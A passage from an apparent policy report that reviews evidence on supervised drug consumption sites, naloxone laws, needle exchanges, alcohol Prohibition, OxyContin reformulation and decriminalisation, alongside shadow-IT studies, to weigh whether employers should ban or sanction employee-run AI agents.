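Supervised drug consumption sites in Canada responded to more than 60,000 overdoses between 2017 and 2024 and reported no deaths on the premises. This is strong evidence that drug use is safer while it is supervised. It is much less clear whether the sites reduce deaths in the surrounding population.

Early studies of supervised consumption sites had mixed results. Marshall and colleagues (*The Lancet*) found that overdose deaths fell within 500 metres of Insite, which opened in Vancouver in 2003, but not farther away. A study of Sydney's site found no change in overdose deaths. Gariépy, Prowse and colleagues (2025), in *Supervised consumption sites and population-level overdose mortality*, reviewed research from the fentanyl era and found six studies, all Canadian.

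The two best studies compared places that had overdose prevention or supervised consumption sites with similar places that didn't. In British Columbia, 25 sites opened in 14 of the province's 89 health areas between 2015 and 2017. Panagiotoglou (2022), in *Evaluating the population-level effects of overdose prevention sites and supervised consumption sites*, found declines in reported overdoses, paramedic call-outs and emergency visits there, but no detectable change in deaths. The analysis left out Vancouver's Downtown Eastside, which had the most deaths, because no other area was similar enough to compare it with. The other study, in Ontario, also found no effect on deaths across the province, although deaths fell in two of its health units, London and Thunder Bay.

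Studies of smaller areas report more favourable results but have weaker designs. Edmonton had about six fewer deaths a month after its sites opened, while Red Deer and Lethbridge saw no change. In Toronto, deaths fell by 67% within 500 metres of a site and by a statistically insignificant 24% further away. Gariépy and colleagues rated the Toronto study at high risk of bias. In a 2026 correction, they added that the study had also adjusted for neighbourhood differences and still found fewer deaths close to the sites.

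### Why coverage matters

A service's effect on total harm is roughly its effect on each user multiplied by the share of users it reaches. One that cuts a person's risk by 60% reduces total harm by 48% if it reaches 80% of users, but by only 3% if it reaches 5%.

Limited reach could explain why supervised sites save people on the premises but don't visibly lower a province's death rate. Gariépy and colleagues cite an estimate that Ontario's sites cover less than 1% of risky drug use in the province. Even in the Downtown Eastside, only about 5% of injections took place under supervision in the early 2000s. If all use is equally risky, preventing every death among 1% of uses would cut deaths by 1%, which is too little for a provincial study to detect. Most people who die of an overdose are at home and alone, and many now smoke their drugs, which few sites allow. Such low coverage also makes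 it hard to credit supervision alone for the 67% fall in Toronto. Chance, other services or changes in where people took drugs probably account for some of it.

Coverage can be much higher, as in the Kenyan study, where needle programmes went from reaching none of the participants to reaching 80% to 86% of them. Des Jarlais, Feelemyer and colleagues (2013), in *High coverage needle/syringe programs for people who inject drugs*, defined high coverage as reaching at least half of the local injecting population. Platt and colleagues found the benefit against hepatitis C in European studies where coverage was high. Coverage in the United States is far lower. Humphrey, Strack and colleagues (2025), in *Implementation Gaps in US Syringe Services Programs, 2022*, found programmes in only 12.5% of counties, and about three-quarters of the counties with the most overdoses had none. According to *Driving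 Time, Distance, and Cost to Access Syringe Services Programs* (2026), 40.2% of Americans live more than half an hour's drive from a programme.

Fischer and colleagues describe a Massachusetts study of naloxone programmes in which opioid overdose deaths fell by 27% in communities with low programme coverage and by 46% in those with high coverage. This is better evidence than survival rates because the study measures deaths in the whole community and the benefit was larger where coverage was higher.

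People may not use a service just because it is legal. In 2010, American states began letting pharmacists dispense naloxone without an individual prescription, but it usually came as an injection that required training until a nasal spray, Narcan, reached the market in 2016. NBER's *Policy Changes and Pharmaceutical Innovation Combine to Increase Naloxone Access* (2025) summarizes a comparison by Peet, Powell and Pacula of laws adopted before and after the spray. The earlier laws raised naloxone sales by 1.4 per 100,000 residents per quarter and had no effect on deaths from heroin and similar opioids. The later laws raised sales by 12.7 and cut those deaths by 39%. Neither the laws nor the spray reduced deaths from fentanyl, for which a single dose is often not enough.

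In the earlier example of a company with 400 agent users, the sanctioned channel reached 85% of them, about the same coverage as Kenya's needle programmes. If it had reached only 5% and attracted nobody new, expected incidents would have fallen from 8.0 to 7.7 a year. An approved agent that takes weeks to obtain, or can't do the tasks people want done, might well reach so few people.

### Whether safer services increase drug use

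The best-known evidence of risk compensation comes from Doleac and Mukherjee (2022), in *The Effects of Naloxone Access Laws on Opioid Abuse, Mortality, and Crime*. States changed their naloxone laws at different times, which created a natural experiment comparing states where the laws had changed with states where they had not. After the laws changed, they found more opioid-related emergency visits and more opioid-related theft, with no net fall in deaths. A 2018 version of the paper also reported a 14% increase in opioid deaths in the Midwest.

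Their explanation was that each use had become less deadly but people were using more. For example, if naloxone cuts the risk of death per use by 20%, a 25% increase in use leaves the number of deaths unchanged, because 0.8 × 1.25 = 1.

Emergency visits are a poor measure of drug use, however. Someone who survives an overdose may go to hospital when they would otherwise have died at home. They may also live to overdose again, a possibility Doleac and Mukherjee raised. Either would increase visits even if no one took greater risks.

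Doleac and Mukherjee's findings have not held up well. Alexeev (2026) re-examined the data in *A closer look at Doleac and Mukherjee (2022)* and reported wrong dates for some laws, invalid statistical tests and internet-search data whose origin could not be verified. After correcting these problems, Alexeev found no increase in emergency admissions. Alexeev called the result "a very precise zero" in *Replication Study Refutes Naloxone “Moral Hazard” Paper*, an article in Filter, a magazine sympathetic to harm reduction.

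Other studies also provide evidence against risk compensation. Rees, Sabia and colleagues (2019), in *With a Little Help from My Friends*, found that naloxone laws were associated with 9% to 11% fewer opioid deaths and no increase in recreational painkiller use. Their data end in 2014, before the nasal spray, so their disagreement with Peet and colleagues is about whether the early laws saved lives. Neither group found that the laws raised deaths. A 2017 review, *Opioid overdose prevention and naloxone rescue kits*, reports that studies of heroin users found no clear sign of greater risk-taking. One likely reason is that naloxone causes sudden withdrawal, which people who use opioids strongly want to avoid. An approved AI agent has no comparable side effect to discourage carelessness.

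Packham (2022), in *Syringe Exchange Programs and Harm Reduction*, presents a more serious challenge. Packham compared 79 American counties where needle exchanges opened between 2009 and 2016 with counties that had none, before and after the openings. HIV diagnoses fell by up to 18.2%, but opioid-related deaths rose by 21.6%, or about 2.1 a year per 100,000 residents. The increase was concentrated in rural counties and in places where exchanges opened after fentanyl arrived in 2013. Packham suggests that free supplies lower the cost of injecting and that exchanges introduce users to each other and to new sources of drugs.

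Packham ran 105 versions of the analysis, and all of them showed more opioid deaths, 76 at the usual level of significance. The HIV result is less robust. HIV fell in 95 versions, but the fall was significant in only 24, even by a looser standard. Packham's statistics therefore don't justify accepting the HIV result while rejecting the one about deaths. A better reason for treating them differently is that many other studies support the HIV result.

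McKenna, reviewing Packham's paper for the R Street Institute, a think tank, argues that exchanges may have opened because deaths were about to rise. Fentanyl reached different places at different times, and health workers who expected it may have pushed for an exchange. Deaths would then rise after the opening even if the exchange had no effect. Packham's controls account for statewide changes but not for fentanyl reaching one county before its neighbour. McKenna also notes that deaths jumped in the year an exchange opened, which seems early for new social networks to have formed. However, exchanges take time to set up, so if rising deaths had prompted the openings, we would expect the rise to start before them, and Packham found no such trend.

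McKenna also objects, less persuasively, that the data omit exchanges that opened and then closed, perhaps because nobody needed them. Packham could find only two closures. A more important limitation is that the study doesn't record which services each exchange offered. *Overdose Education and Naloxone Distribution Within Syringe Service Programs* (Lambdin, Bluthenthal and colleagues, 2020) cites a 2013 survey in which only 55% of American programmes had a naloxone service. By 2021 more than 90% did, according to *State and Local Syringe Distribution Laws*. Even if Packham is right about the period up to 2016, the result may not apply to exchanges today.

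No later study appears to have repeated Packham's design, so the question remains open. In Stockholm, opioid overdose deaths among needle-programme participants fell from 29.4 to 5.9 per 1,000 person-years. Karolinska Institutet (2026) says the decline coincided with the start of naloxone distribution there in 2018. Participants also reported using fewer opioids, which is the opposite of risk compensation, but there was no comparison group, so other causes are possible. A simulation from CU Anschutz, published in June 2026, projects up to 39,600 additional deaths over five years if the United States makes deep cuts to funding for needle programmes. Its result depends on what its makers assumed the programmes do, so it can't settle whether Packham is right.

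If Packham is right, a service can protect people from one harm while increasing their exposure to another that it wasn't designed to prevent. Clean needles prevent infection but don't change the strength of the drug. An approved agent could have the same flaw if it stopped employees from leaking files but made them more willing to let it change production code.

### Contact with people who were hidden

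Advocates also value needle programmes for reaching people who otherwise avoid services. Drug Policy Facts' *Harm Reduction Service Programs / Syringe Service Programs / Needle Exchange Programs* quotes a description of people who inject drugs as an "often hidden" population that the programmes reach. According to a widely repeated figure, cited in *Kaposi Sarcoma in the United States* for example, programme users are five times as likely as other people who inject drugs to enter treatment and three times as likely to stop using drugs. People who want help are probably more likely to visit a needle programme, so the programmes don't account for the whole difference.

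Population-level studies have found mixed results. According to a Cato Institute brief on their work, Peet and colleagues found that treatment for opioid addiction increased after naloxone nasal spray became available in states with naloxone laws. In Kenya, people on agonist treatment had nearly three times the odds of receiving HIV drugs. By contrast, Packham reports that only 1% of clients at a needle exchange in Portsmouth, Ohio, accepted a referral to treatment, and that opening an exchange in an urban area had no detectable effect on treatment admissions. Packham's explanation is that treatment centres were already full, in which case reaching more people who needed a place would have made little difference.

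## Public-health studies of bans and of their repeal

The effect of a ban is easier to study when a government introduces or lifts one, or when a product disappears from the market. In most of these cases, people used less of the product when it was banned or unavailable. Whether harm also fell depended largely on what they did instead.

### Alcohol Prohibition

From January 1920 to December 1933, the US Constitution prohibited making, selling and transporting alcohol, but not drinking or owning it (Jacks, Pendakur and Shigeoka, 2020, *Urban Mortality and the Repeal of Federal Prohibition*).

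Nobody kept reliable records of illegal alcohol sales, so Miron and Zwiebel, in *Alcohol Consumption During Prohibition*, inferred how much people drank from statistics on deaths, mental health and crime. They estimate that drinking fell at first to about 30% of its earlier level, then rose within several years to 60% or 70%. Drinking was about the same just after repeal as in Prohibition's last years. On these figures, the ban still prevented roughly a third of drinking after more than a decade, which is evidence against the popular claim that bans never reduce use.

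Another measure is deaths from cirrhosis, a scarring of the liver often caused by heavy drinking. The death rate averaged 7.3 per 100,000 during Prohibition and 11.5 in the other years between 1900 and 1997. Dills and Miron (2003), in *Alcohol Prohibition and Cirrhosis*, show that cirrhosis deaths began falling in 1908 and had almost reached their low point by 1919. Earlier writers therefore overstated Prohibition's effect when they compared a year such as 1915 with one such as 1925 and credited it with a fall of almost 50%. State bans don't explain the early decline, since some of the steepest falls came in states that had none, such as New York and Pennsylvania. The 1918 flu epidemic, the war and lower immigration may have contributed.

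Dills and Miron estimate that national Prohibition reduced cirrhosis deaths by 10% to 20%. This is roughly consistent with estimates of drinking. They calculate that a 10% change in drinking changes cirrhosis deaths by 4% to 7%, so a 35% fall in drinking would imply 14% to 25% fewer deaths. But different versions of their analysis gave results ranging from a 31% fall in deaths to a 21% rise. An earlier paper, *The Effect of Alcohol Prohibition on Alcohol Consumption* (Miron 1999), concluded that Prohibition had a modest effect on drinking and might even have increased it. Most of the evidence points to a reduction, but its size is uncertain.

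State bans before 1920 had little effect on cirrhosis, perhaps because many were weak. Under Alabama's law, for example, any citizen could still import two quarts of spirits every fifteen days.

Prohibition also made some of the remaining drinking more dangerous. Bootleggers redistilled industrial alcohol, and in the mid-1920s federal authorities ordered manufacturers to add more methanol, a poison that redistilling hardly removes. Jacks and colleagues estimated the harm by comparing cities that allowed alcohol sales again at different times after 1933. Deaths from accidents not involving cars fell by 11.6% once a city allowed sales, or about 3,277 a year across the cities affected. The researchers attribute this mainly to fewer poisonings. Their evidence for this is indirect because the category also includes lightning strikes and animal attacks, but more detailed records from Ohio show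 a 30% fall in one group of acute poisonings.

However, the same economists found in *Infant Mortality and the Repeal of Federal Prohibition* (2021) that infant deaths rose by 4.0% in counties that allowed alcohol again and by 4.7% in neighbouring counties that didn't. This meant 26,960 additional infant deaths over the period they studied. They conclude that repeal probably harmed public health in the short run, even though it made alcohol less poisonous.

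If people drink 65% as much as before, each drink has to become about 54% more harmful for total harm to stay the same. Poisoned alcohol killed thousands of people, but on these estimates those deaths didn't outweigh the benefit of less drinking.

### OxyContin and heroin

OxyContin is a painkiller that releases an opioid, oxycodone, over twelve hours. Anyone who crushed the original pill could get the whole dose at once. On 5 August 2010 its manufacturer, Purdue Pharma, stopped shipping that version, without public notice, and four days later it began shipping only pills that were hard to crush. Patients who swallowed the new pills as prescribed still got pain relief. For people who misused the drug, the change worked much like an enforced ban, although some got around it by baking the pills or soaking them in solvents.

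Misuse of OxyContin fell by about 40% after a version that was harder to abuse replaced the original in 2010. Heroin deaths, which had changed little for a decade, more than tripled between 2010 and 2014. Alpert, Powell and Pacula (2018), in *Supply-Side Drug Policy in the Presence of Substitutes*, found that heroin deaths rose most in states where many people had misused OxyContin, as would be expected if the new pill had caused the increase. Before 2010, heroin deaths had followed nearly the same path in states with high and low misuse. The researchers estimate that the new pill could account for as much as 80% of the rise up to 2013. Total overdose deaths didn't change, because the extra heroin deaths roughly equalled the painkiller deaths avoided.

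Evans, Lieber and Power (2018), in *How the Reformulation of OxyContin Ignited the Heroin Epidemic*, reached the same conclusion from monthly data. Heroin deaths began climbing in September 2010, one month after the reformulation. None of the seven other opioids they checked showed a downturn at that time, so a general crackdown on painkillers is an unlikely explanation. The rise in deaths was steepest in states with both heavy oxycodone use and an established heroin market.

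Some researchers doubt that the new pill mattered so much. Heroin use was already rising before 2010, according to a review that Alpert and colleagues cite, but they reply that this doesn't explain the abrupt change that year. *The effects of opioid policy changes on transitions from prescription opioids*, a study based on qualitative data, describes the evidence on restrictions and heroin as limited and mixed, and notes that only a small proportion of people with opioid prescriptions seem to switch. But most people with prescriptions don't misuse the drug, and deaths can rise a lot even if only a minority of those who do misuse it switch. In a survey of 153 OxyContin users that Alpert and colleagues cite, about 23% had replaced it with heroin and only 3% had stopped misusing drugs. If a fifth of users switch to something five times as deadly, deaths stay the same even if everyone else quits.

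The longer-term results are worse. Powell and Pacula (2020), in *The Evolving Consequences of OxyContin Reformulation on Drug Overdoses*, followed the same states until 2017 and found that total overdose deaths had grown more where OxyContin misuse had been common. A state one standard deviation above average in misuse had about 4.7 more overdose deaths per 100,000 people than it would otherwise have had. They think that new customers enlarged the illegal market and that dealers then mixed fentanyl into heroin and cocaine. They had expected the new pill to save lives later by reducing the number of people who became dependent, but first-time admissions for opioid treatment didn't fall. The 2017 estimate is less certain than the evidence on when people switched to heroin, because other differences between the states had seven years to build up.

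### Flavoured e-cigarettes and cigarettes

OxyContin users moved from a regulated drug to an unregulated one. Bans on flavoured e-cigarettes can also push people towards a more dangerous product, cigarettes, which the same shops sell.

*E-cigarette Flavor Restrictions' Effects on Tobacco Product Sales* (Friedman, Liber and colleagues, 2023) matched American flavor restrictions to retail sales. Shops sold 12 more cigarettes for every small e-cigarette pod they didn't sell because of a restriction. Sales rose even for the brands that under-age smokers disproportionately use. On these figures, a restriction improves health in the short run only if one pod does more damage than 12 cigarettes. *Sales Data Indicate That Restrictions on Flavored Vaping Products Encourage Smoking*, in the libertarian magazine Reason, quotes the researchers' conclusion that any health benefits are "likely small or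 even negative".

Sales figures can't show whether the same people switched, but surveys help. *The Effect of E-Cigarette Flavor Bans on Tobacco Use* found that restrictions cut frequent and daily vaping among young people by 1.2 to 2.5 percentage points, but that some people took up cigarettes instead, most clearly at ages 18 to 20. HealthDay's *Bans of flavored e-cigarettes may have shifted some to traditional smoking* (2025) describes a later analysis of four national datasets by Henry Saffer and colleagues, which also suggests that some groups shifted towards smoking. A restriction could still do more good than harm over decades if it kept enough teenagers from becoming addicted to nicotine, but these studies cover too short a period to settle that.

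### Oregon's Measure 110

Decriminalization removes criminal penalties, usually for possessing small amounts of a drug, while selling it stays illegal. Oregon became the first American state to decriminalize hard drugs when Measure 110 took effect in 2021. People caught with small amounts were fined $100 instead of arrested. According to Scientific American, Oregon's overdose deaths rose by 41% within a year, compared with 13% nationally, and many people blamed the measure.

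Fentanyl spread through Oregon's drug supply at about the same time as the state decriminalized drugs, which makes their effects hard to separate (Brown University, 2024, describing research by some of its staff). In *Drug decriminalization, fentanyl, and fatal overdoses in Oregon*, Zoorob, Park and colleagues (2024) tried to separate them with a synthetic control, which combines data from other places to estimate what would have happened in Oregon without decriminalization. They compared Oregon with 48 states and the District of Columbia, none of which had decriminalized drugs.

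Before the researchers adjusted for fentanyl, Oregon's decriminalization measure appeared to have increased overdose deaths. After they did, the estimate was slightly negative, at −0.51 with a standard error of 0.61, which is indistinguishable from zero. Drug Policy Facts' *Increase in Overdose Deaths Unrelated to Decriminalization of Possession* reproduces their explanation of why studies that ignore fentanyl can go wrong. A synthetic control estimates the law's effect correctly only if nothing else that affects deaths changed in Oregon at the same time.

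The adjustment for fentanyl is probably right, but it assumes that decriminalization did not help fentanyl spread. If it did, the adjustment would hide part of the law's effect. That seems unlikely to explain much, since fentanyl also took over drug markets in states that had not decriminalized drugs. The standard error is large enough that a modest rise or fall in deaths remains possible.

Oregon made drug possession a crime again before this study appeared. The governor signed the bill in April 2024, and Filter's *Oregon Drug Decrim Did Not Increase Overdose Deaths, Analysis Shows* reports that possession carried up to 180 days in jail from 1 September. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that opposes drug prohibition, objects that Oregon had begun expanding its treatment and harm-reduction services only eight months before legislators acted. For most of the time it was in force,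 then, Measure 110 mainly tested the effect of removing a penalty while changing little else.

### British Columbia's pilot

On 31 January 2023, British Columbia began a three-year pilot that let adults carry up to 2.5 grams in total of opioids, cocaine, methamphetamine and MDMA. It was meant to help people ask for treatment without fear of prosecution, so it was partly an attempt to bring hidden drug use into the open.

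Critics blamed British Columbia's drug decriminalization pilot for disorder in public places. WTOP's *British Columbia ending its 3-year drug decriminalization pilot project* (2026) reports that in 2024 the government restricted legal possession to private homes, shelters, clinics and sites such as supervised consumption rooms. In January 2026 the health minister, Josie Osborne, announced that the province would not renew the pilot. In a statement printed in Fraser Valley Today's *B.C. ending its 3-year drug decriminalization pilot project*, she said it "has not delivered the results we hoped for".

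Supporters disagree. Garth Mullins of the Vancouver Area Network of Drug Users, who helped negotiate the policy, told Rabb (2026), in *B.C.'s drug decriminalization pilot ends, questions remain over path forward*, that the pilot never had a real chance because the government cut it back so soon. Neither the minister's disappointment nor Mullins's defence is an estimate of the pilot's effect on deaths or treatment. The pilot's end is better evidence about politics, because a government under pressure will respond to what voters can see, and they can see disorder in the street but not the overdoses that didn't happen.

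### Portugal's law and its treatment services

In 2001 Portugal decriminalized possession of small amounts of any drug. Drug use remained illegal, and police refer users to panels called dissuasion commissions, which can impose fines and recommend treatment. The Independent reports that treatment is voluntary. Portugal also expanded its health services for people who use drugs, so later outcomes reflect both changes.

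The fall in drug-related imprisonment is the effect easiest to attribute to Portugal's decriminalisation law. UNSW's *Was decriminalisation effective in Portugal* (2024) reports that the share of prisoners held for drug-related offences fell from 44% in 1999 to 21% in 2008. New HIV infections from syringes also fell sharply, but that was probably due more to health services than to the law, although decriminalisation may make people less afraid to collect clean needles.

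Spending doesn't separate the effects of the law from those of the health services either. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2020), Portugal spent 9% more on treatment and other health care in the decade after 2000 than it had in 1999, while the costs of legal proceedings and lost productivity fell by around 25%. The total social cost of drugs fell by 18%. The law explains the lower legal costs, but people may have worked more because they were out of prison or because they were in treatment. Transform, a British group that campaigns for drug reform, reports in *Drug decriminalisation in Portugal* that deaths dropped dramatically in the first five years and have risen since 2011. Even Transform credits the health services as well as the law.

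### How drug use compares with agent use at work

None of these studies took place in an office. Whether their findings apply to employee-run agents depends on whether offices share the conditions that produced those results.

People who depend on opioids become ill when they stop, whereas the analyst from the earlier example would lose three hours every Monday without OpenClaw. A ban on agents should therefore deter a larger share of users than a ban on drugs, provided the employer enforces it. Evidence on alcohol gives this some support. Dills and Miron cite research in which heavy drinkers barely responded to higher prices, and they suggest that cirrhosis tracks heavy drinking better than moderate drinking. The small effect on cirrhosis may therefore hide a larger effect on casual drinkers, whom most employees with agents probably resemble more closely. A software developer who needs an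 agent to meet deadlines would be harder to deter, and may also have access to more sensitive systems. Bans on agents therefore probably reduce use, but the percentages from Prohibition can't be used to estimate by how much.

The harm also falls on different people. Someone who injects with a clean needle mainly protects their own health, while an analyst who switches to an approved agent mainly protects the employer and the clients whose contracts are in the mailbox. Safety is therefore a weaker reason for the analyst to switch, so the approved agent has to attract users by being convenient. A common moral argument for harm reduction, that adults may take risks with their own bodies, doesn't apply here. The infant deaths after repeal are a closer parallel, because other people's drinking harmed infants even in counties that had stayed dry. Similarly, a company that bans agents can still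 lose its files through a supplier that allows them.

Employers have much more control than governments. A government can't inspect every home, but an employer usually owns the laptop and runs the mail system, so it can revoke an agent's access to a mailbox even when the agent runs on Meta's servers. It can also give the analyst much less reason to run an agent, by having the IT department automate the Monday report or by dropping the report if nobody needs it. The failure of weak state alcohol laws is therefore a poor argument against a ban that an employer can enforce.

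Purdue's new pill is a better comparison for an enforced ban. Purdue removed a dangerous feature from every new pill it shipped and kept the drug's legitimate use. Misuse of the pill fell sharply, but Purdue had no control over heroin, and some users switched to it. An employer likewise has no control over the analyst's home computer. If it blocks agents but leaves it easy to move files out of the company, employees could switch to running agents on those files at home.

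A workplace ban might also do better than Purdue did, because the next-best option at work isn't necessarily more dangerous. Some employees would go back to doing the report by hand or pasting a few paragraphs into a chatbot. Others would connect a personal cloud agent that IT can't see. The drug studies can't be used to predict how many would do each, and their figures of 12 cigarettes per pod and one heroin death for each painkiller death prevented don't apply to software. The nearest substitute still matters, though. Heroin deaths rose most where heroin was already easy to get, and personal agents have been very easy to get since the autumn of 2026.

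Employers also have the advantage that an approved agent can do exactly the same task as a forbidden one, whereas methadone prevents withdrawal without giving people everything they sought from heroin. An approved agent that can't open email lacks this advantage and is a poor replacement, like an unflavoured e-cigarette for someone who vaped for the flavour.

The last difference is how much harm a single accident can do. An overdose usually kills one person, so public-health researchers can reasonably judge a policy by how many people it reaches, but one employee's agent can expose every customer's records. Suppose 400 people at a company use agents, and ten of them can change its production systems. A ban that deters the other 390 eliminates 97.5% of users but leaves the ten who could do the most damage. Infectious disease is a partial parallel, since one person's shared needle can start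 an outbreak, but an outbreak takes weeks or months to grow and an agent can delete a shared folder in seconds. A health department would welcome a 60% drop in infections, but a similar average improvement might not reassure a company that a single leak could ruin. This is a reason to limit what any agent can reach, whether or not the employer also bans unapproved ones.

Drinkers were poisoned during Prohibition because the ban had replaced legal distillers with bootleggers. A ban on OpenClaw mostly doesn't create this danger, because an employee who ignores it usually downloads the same version as before. There are exceptions, such as an employee who gets around a block by using an unknown reseller. But the argument that hidden agents are riskier has to rest mainly on other grounds, such as employees being afraid to ask for advice or report mistakes.

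The way bans weakened over time is more likely to apply to workplace AI agents. Drinking under Prohibition roughly doubled from its early low within several years, and the worst effects of reformulating OxyContin did not appear until 2013 or later. Both measures would have looked better after one year than after seven. New agents appear far faster than bootleggers could build distilleries, so an employer that measures use a month after banning them will probably overestimate how well the ban works.

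The studies of decriminalization are relevant to an employer considering dropping a ban it doesn't enforce. In Oregon, removing the penalty had no detectable effect on deaths, as one would expect if people kept using the same drugs in the same way. If an employer drops its ban and offers nothing else, the analyst's OpenClaw keeps the same access to the same mailbox. The analyst might now be willing to talk about it, as British Columbia hoped drug users would be. Portugal's experience suggests that dropping the penalty and offering a good alternative can accompany large improvements, but it doesn't show how much each contributes. An employer could learn more about their separate effects by introducing an approved agent in some departments first and lifting the ban there a few months later.

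## Studies of shadow IT, personal devices and security rules at work

Long before AI agents existed, employees used software and phones at work that their IT departments had not approved. Most of the employees in these studies broke the rules to get their work done, so they resemble the analyst with OpenClaw more closely than drinkers or drug users do. But hardly any of the studies count incidents. *Causing factors, outcomes, and governance of Shadow IT and business-managed IT* (Klotz, Kopper and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 107 publications. Most relied on interviews, and only 16 had a quantitative design. The research is therefore much better evidence of why people turn to unapproved tools than of which policy reduces harm.

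### Causes and extent

Silic and Back (2014), in *Shadow IT*, analysed the unapproved software on computers at a Fortune 500 company. The most used kinds were utility tools, content apps and "greynet" programs. Employees install greynet programs themselves, and these programs can get past network controls. Skype, for example, worked through most company firewalls.

In the publications that Klotz and colleagues reviewed, the two most common explanations for shadow IT, each in 41% of them, are shortcomings in the official systems and poor understanding between the IT department and the rest of the business. One fifth of the publications cite slow IT departments. These percentages measure how often researchers mention a cause, which may differ from how much it matters.

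Haag and colleagues, cited in a review by Klotz and colleagues, found that people who used a shadow system and people who didn't rated the official system equally useful. They concluded that improving the official system would probably not stop shadow use. This complicates the main argument for offering an approved agent, which is that better official tools should reduce shadow IT if poor ones cause it. Some employees may want an additional tool, or copy their coworkers, which other studies in the review also found.

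Estimates of how many employees use shadow IT vary widely. Klotz and colleagues cite an estimate that 80% of employees use unapproved software. *Shadow IT Transformation in the Post-Pandemic Digital Workplace* (2025), a review of 67 studies, puts adoption at 30% to 40% before the pandemic and 41% in 2022, and repeats a projection of 75% by 2027. Canale and Soulis trace the last two figures to the research firm Gartner, which was counting employees who "acquire, modify or create technology outside IT's visibility". That could include someone who builds a spreadsheet, so those figures can't be compared directly with the 80%.

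Many employees who break the rules don't know it. In one study that Klotz and colleagues cite, this was true of 80% of those who violated IT standards. In another, four of nine organizations had no policy on shadow IT. Telling people the rule takes little effort and might be enough to get some of them to comply.

Others break rules knowingly. Security Magazine reports a survey of more than 500 business professionals in which 51% said they keep using their preferred applications even when their employer specifically prohibits them. Cerby, which sells software for managing such applications, commissioned the survey. Even at face value, the figure is compatible with prohibition deterring some people. If all the respondents would otherwise have used forbidden applications, the rule deterred 49% of them. In the earlier example with 400 agent users, a ban with that effect would beat having no rule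 but not a sanctioned channel. The true effect is probably smaller, because some of the 49% never wanted a forbidden application.

### Three ways of governing shadow IT

For *Exploring the Shadows* (2012), Györy, Cleven and colleagues interviewed senior managers, mostly heads of IT, at ten Swiss and German organizations and found three approaches.

Some organizations tried to control all technology centrally. The head of IT at a public agency said it had dismissed two people that year for installing their own software. Central control can keep risk low and lets the organization share systems and support, but the IT department has to anticipate what everyone will need. At one car company, each member of the IT staff supported 80 users.

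A university department instead let its 150 users choose their own tools, treated shadow IT as its main source of innovation, and concentrated on protecting central systems. The local head of IT warned that this approach required skilled and responsible users. Györy and colleagues doubt that it would work in a large organization.

A third group set boundaries and allowed freedom inside them. For example, a finance company let designers use Macs if they handled security and support themselves, while IT provided only the basic infrastructure. A sanctioned channel for agents follows the same logic. Its main drawback, which several of the managers mentioned, is the high cost of setting it up securely.

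Nearly all the organizations controlled software centrally, but most let employees write their own scripts and macros. That made sense when a macro could only do what its author had written, but home-made agents now fall into the same category.

Györy and colleagues carried out part of the research in the interest of Salesforce, which sells online services that business departments can buy without going through IT. They also didn't measure breaches, so the study can't show which approach was safest.

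Klotz and colleagues conclude from the wider literature that a complete ban on shadow IT is unreasonable because it would lose its benefits and discourage employees. They make an exception for critical processes and highly regulated businesses. Their conclusion weighs benefits against drawbacks, but few of the studies behind it measured either.

### A company with approved tools and a rule against others

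The closest parallel to approving one agent and banning others only in written policy is a large professional services firm in the Netherlands. It had an internal store of approved applications and a policy that employees should use only the organization's tools for work. Employees could still install other programs after typing a justification into a prompt. The firm checked installed software against a blocklist and emailed employees who had programs on the list.

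van Acken, Jansen and colleagues (2024), in *Who is the IT Department Anyway*, surveyed 450 of the firm's employees in 2023 and interviewed 32. Almost two-thirds had used self-installed applications on client projects, and 46% had used them for general work. An approved store and a written rule clearly didn't eliminate unapproved tools. The survey has no comparison group, though, so use might have been higher still without the store or the rule.

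The most common reason, given by ten of the interviewees, was that the approved tools lacked a function they needed. Eight mentioned habit. Four said a client required the tool, a reason that would remain however much the firm improved its own store.

The firm also let employees submit new software to an online service desk for approval, which involved checks on licences, vendors and compliance, but they rarely did. One manager didn't know who the IT department was and described a request as a negotiation that had to be won. Employees who asked risked being refused when they still had client work to do, and they could avoid that risk by simply installing the program. An employer that wants staff to ask before they run an agent has to make asking less risky than running it without asking.

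Knowing the risks didn't reliably stop people from using shadow IT. Of the 32 interviewees, 23 associated it with data leaks, and some of the people who described the risks used such tools anyway.

Some employees in client-facing jobs moved the risk to their clients' machines. Seven of the 21 whom van Acken and colleagues interviewed worked on laptops provided by clients, where the client's rules applied to the software. This can be sensible, but it means that a firm could have no unapproved agents on its own machines while its staff run agents on clients' laptops.

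### What became of 27 shadow systems

An employer that discovers an unapproved tool can remove, replace or adopt it. Fürstenau, Rothe and Sandner (2020), in *Leaving the Shadow*, interviewed 29 people about 27 shadow systems at organizations based in Germany and Switzerland. The systems ranged from a home-made planning database to software that simulated disasters for a reinsurance company.

| What happened after discovery | Systems |
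|---|---|
| Removed without a replacement | 4 |
| Replaced by another system | 11 |
| Kept, with the IT department in charge | 4 |
| Kept, with the business department in charge | 8 |

Organizations kept 12 of the 27 systems and removed only four outright. Zimmermann, Rentrop and Felden (2017), in *Multiple case study on the nature and management of shadow information technology*, found a similar reluctance to discard systems. In 62% of the cases they studied at three companies, management decided to rebuild the system or move some of the work on it to the IT department.

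Quality largely determined whether a system survived. Fürstenau and colleagues looked for technical weaknesses, such as outdated software, and social ones, such as dependence on a single person who might leave. Fourteen of the 15 discontinued systems had both, while ten of the 12 surviving systems had neither. One discontinued system, which directed a recycling company's trucks, ran on an obsolete version of Windows, and the contractor building it went bankrupt.

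Systems with many users were also harder to remove. Organizations discontinued only two of the eight, because other work had come to depend on the rest. The same could happen with agents, which is a reason to find them while removal is still an option. IT can remove the analyst's OpenClaw in an afternoon if it produces one report, but after a year three departments may depend on its figures.

When a system was worth keeping, the IT department tended to take it over if policies were strict, and the business department tended to keep it if they were relaxed. Trust made replacement easier. At one IT services firm, the employee who had built a planning database was willing to share what they knew because they helped build its successor instead of being blamed for the original. Fürstenau and colleagues warn that removing a system people value, without a reason they accept, can damage trust further.

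These proportions probably don't describe shadow IT in general. The researchers could study only systems that people were willing to discuss, they asked for cases that interviewees considered critical or revealing, and they usually heard about each system from one person. The study also didn't record breaches before or after discovery, so a system that worked well may not have been secure.

### Personal phones and laptops

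Employers faced a similar choice when employees began reading work email on their own phones. They could forbid it, allow it without conditions, or allow it through software that controls access to company data.

Employers have two main ways to control access from personal phones. Device management gives the employer some authority over the whole phone, such as the power to require a passcode or to erase the phone if it is lost. A container is a separate encrypted area for work apps and files. The employer can stop employees from copying data out of the container and can erase the container without deleting their personal photos. Employees may accept a container more readily because it leaves the rest of the phone private.

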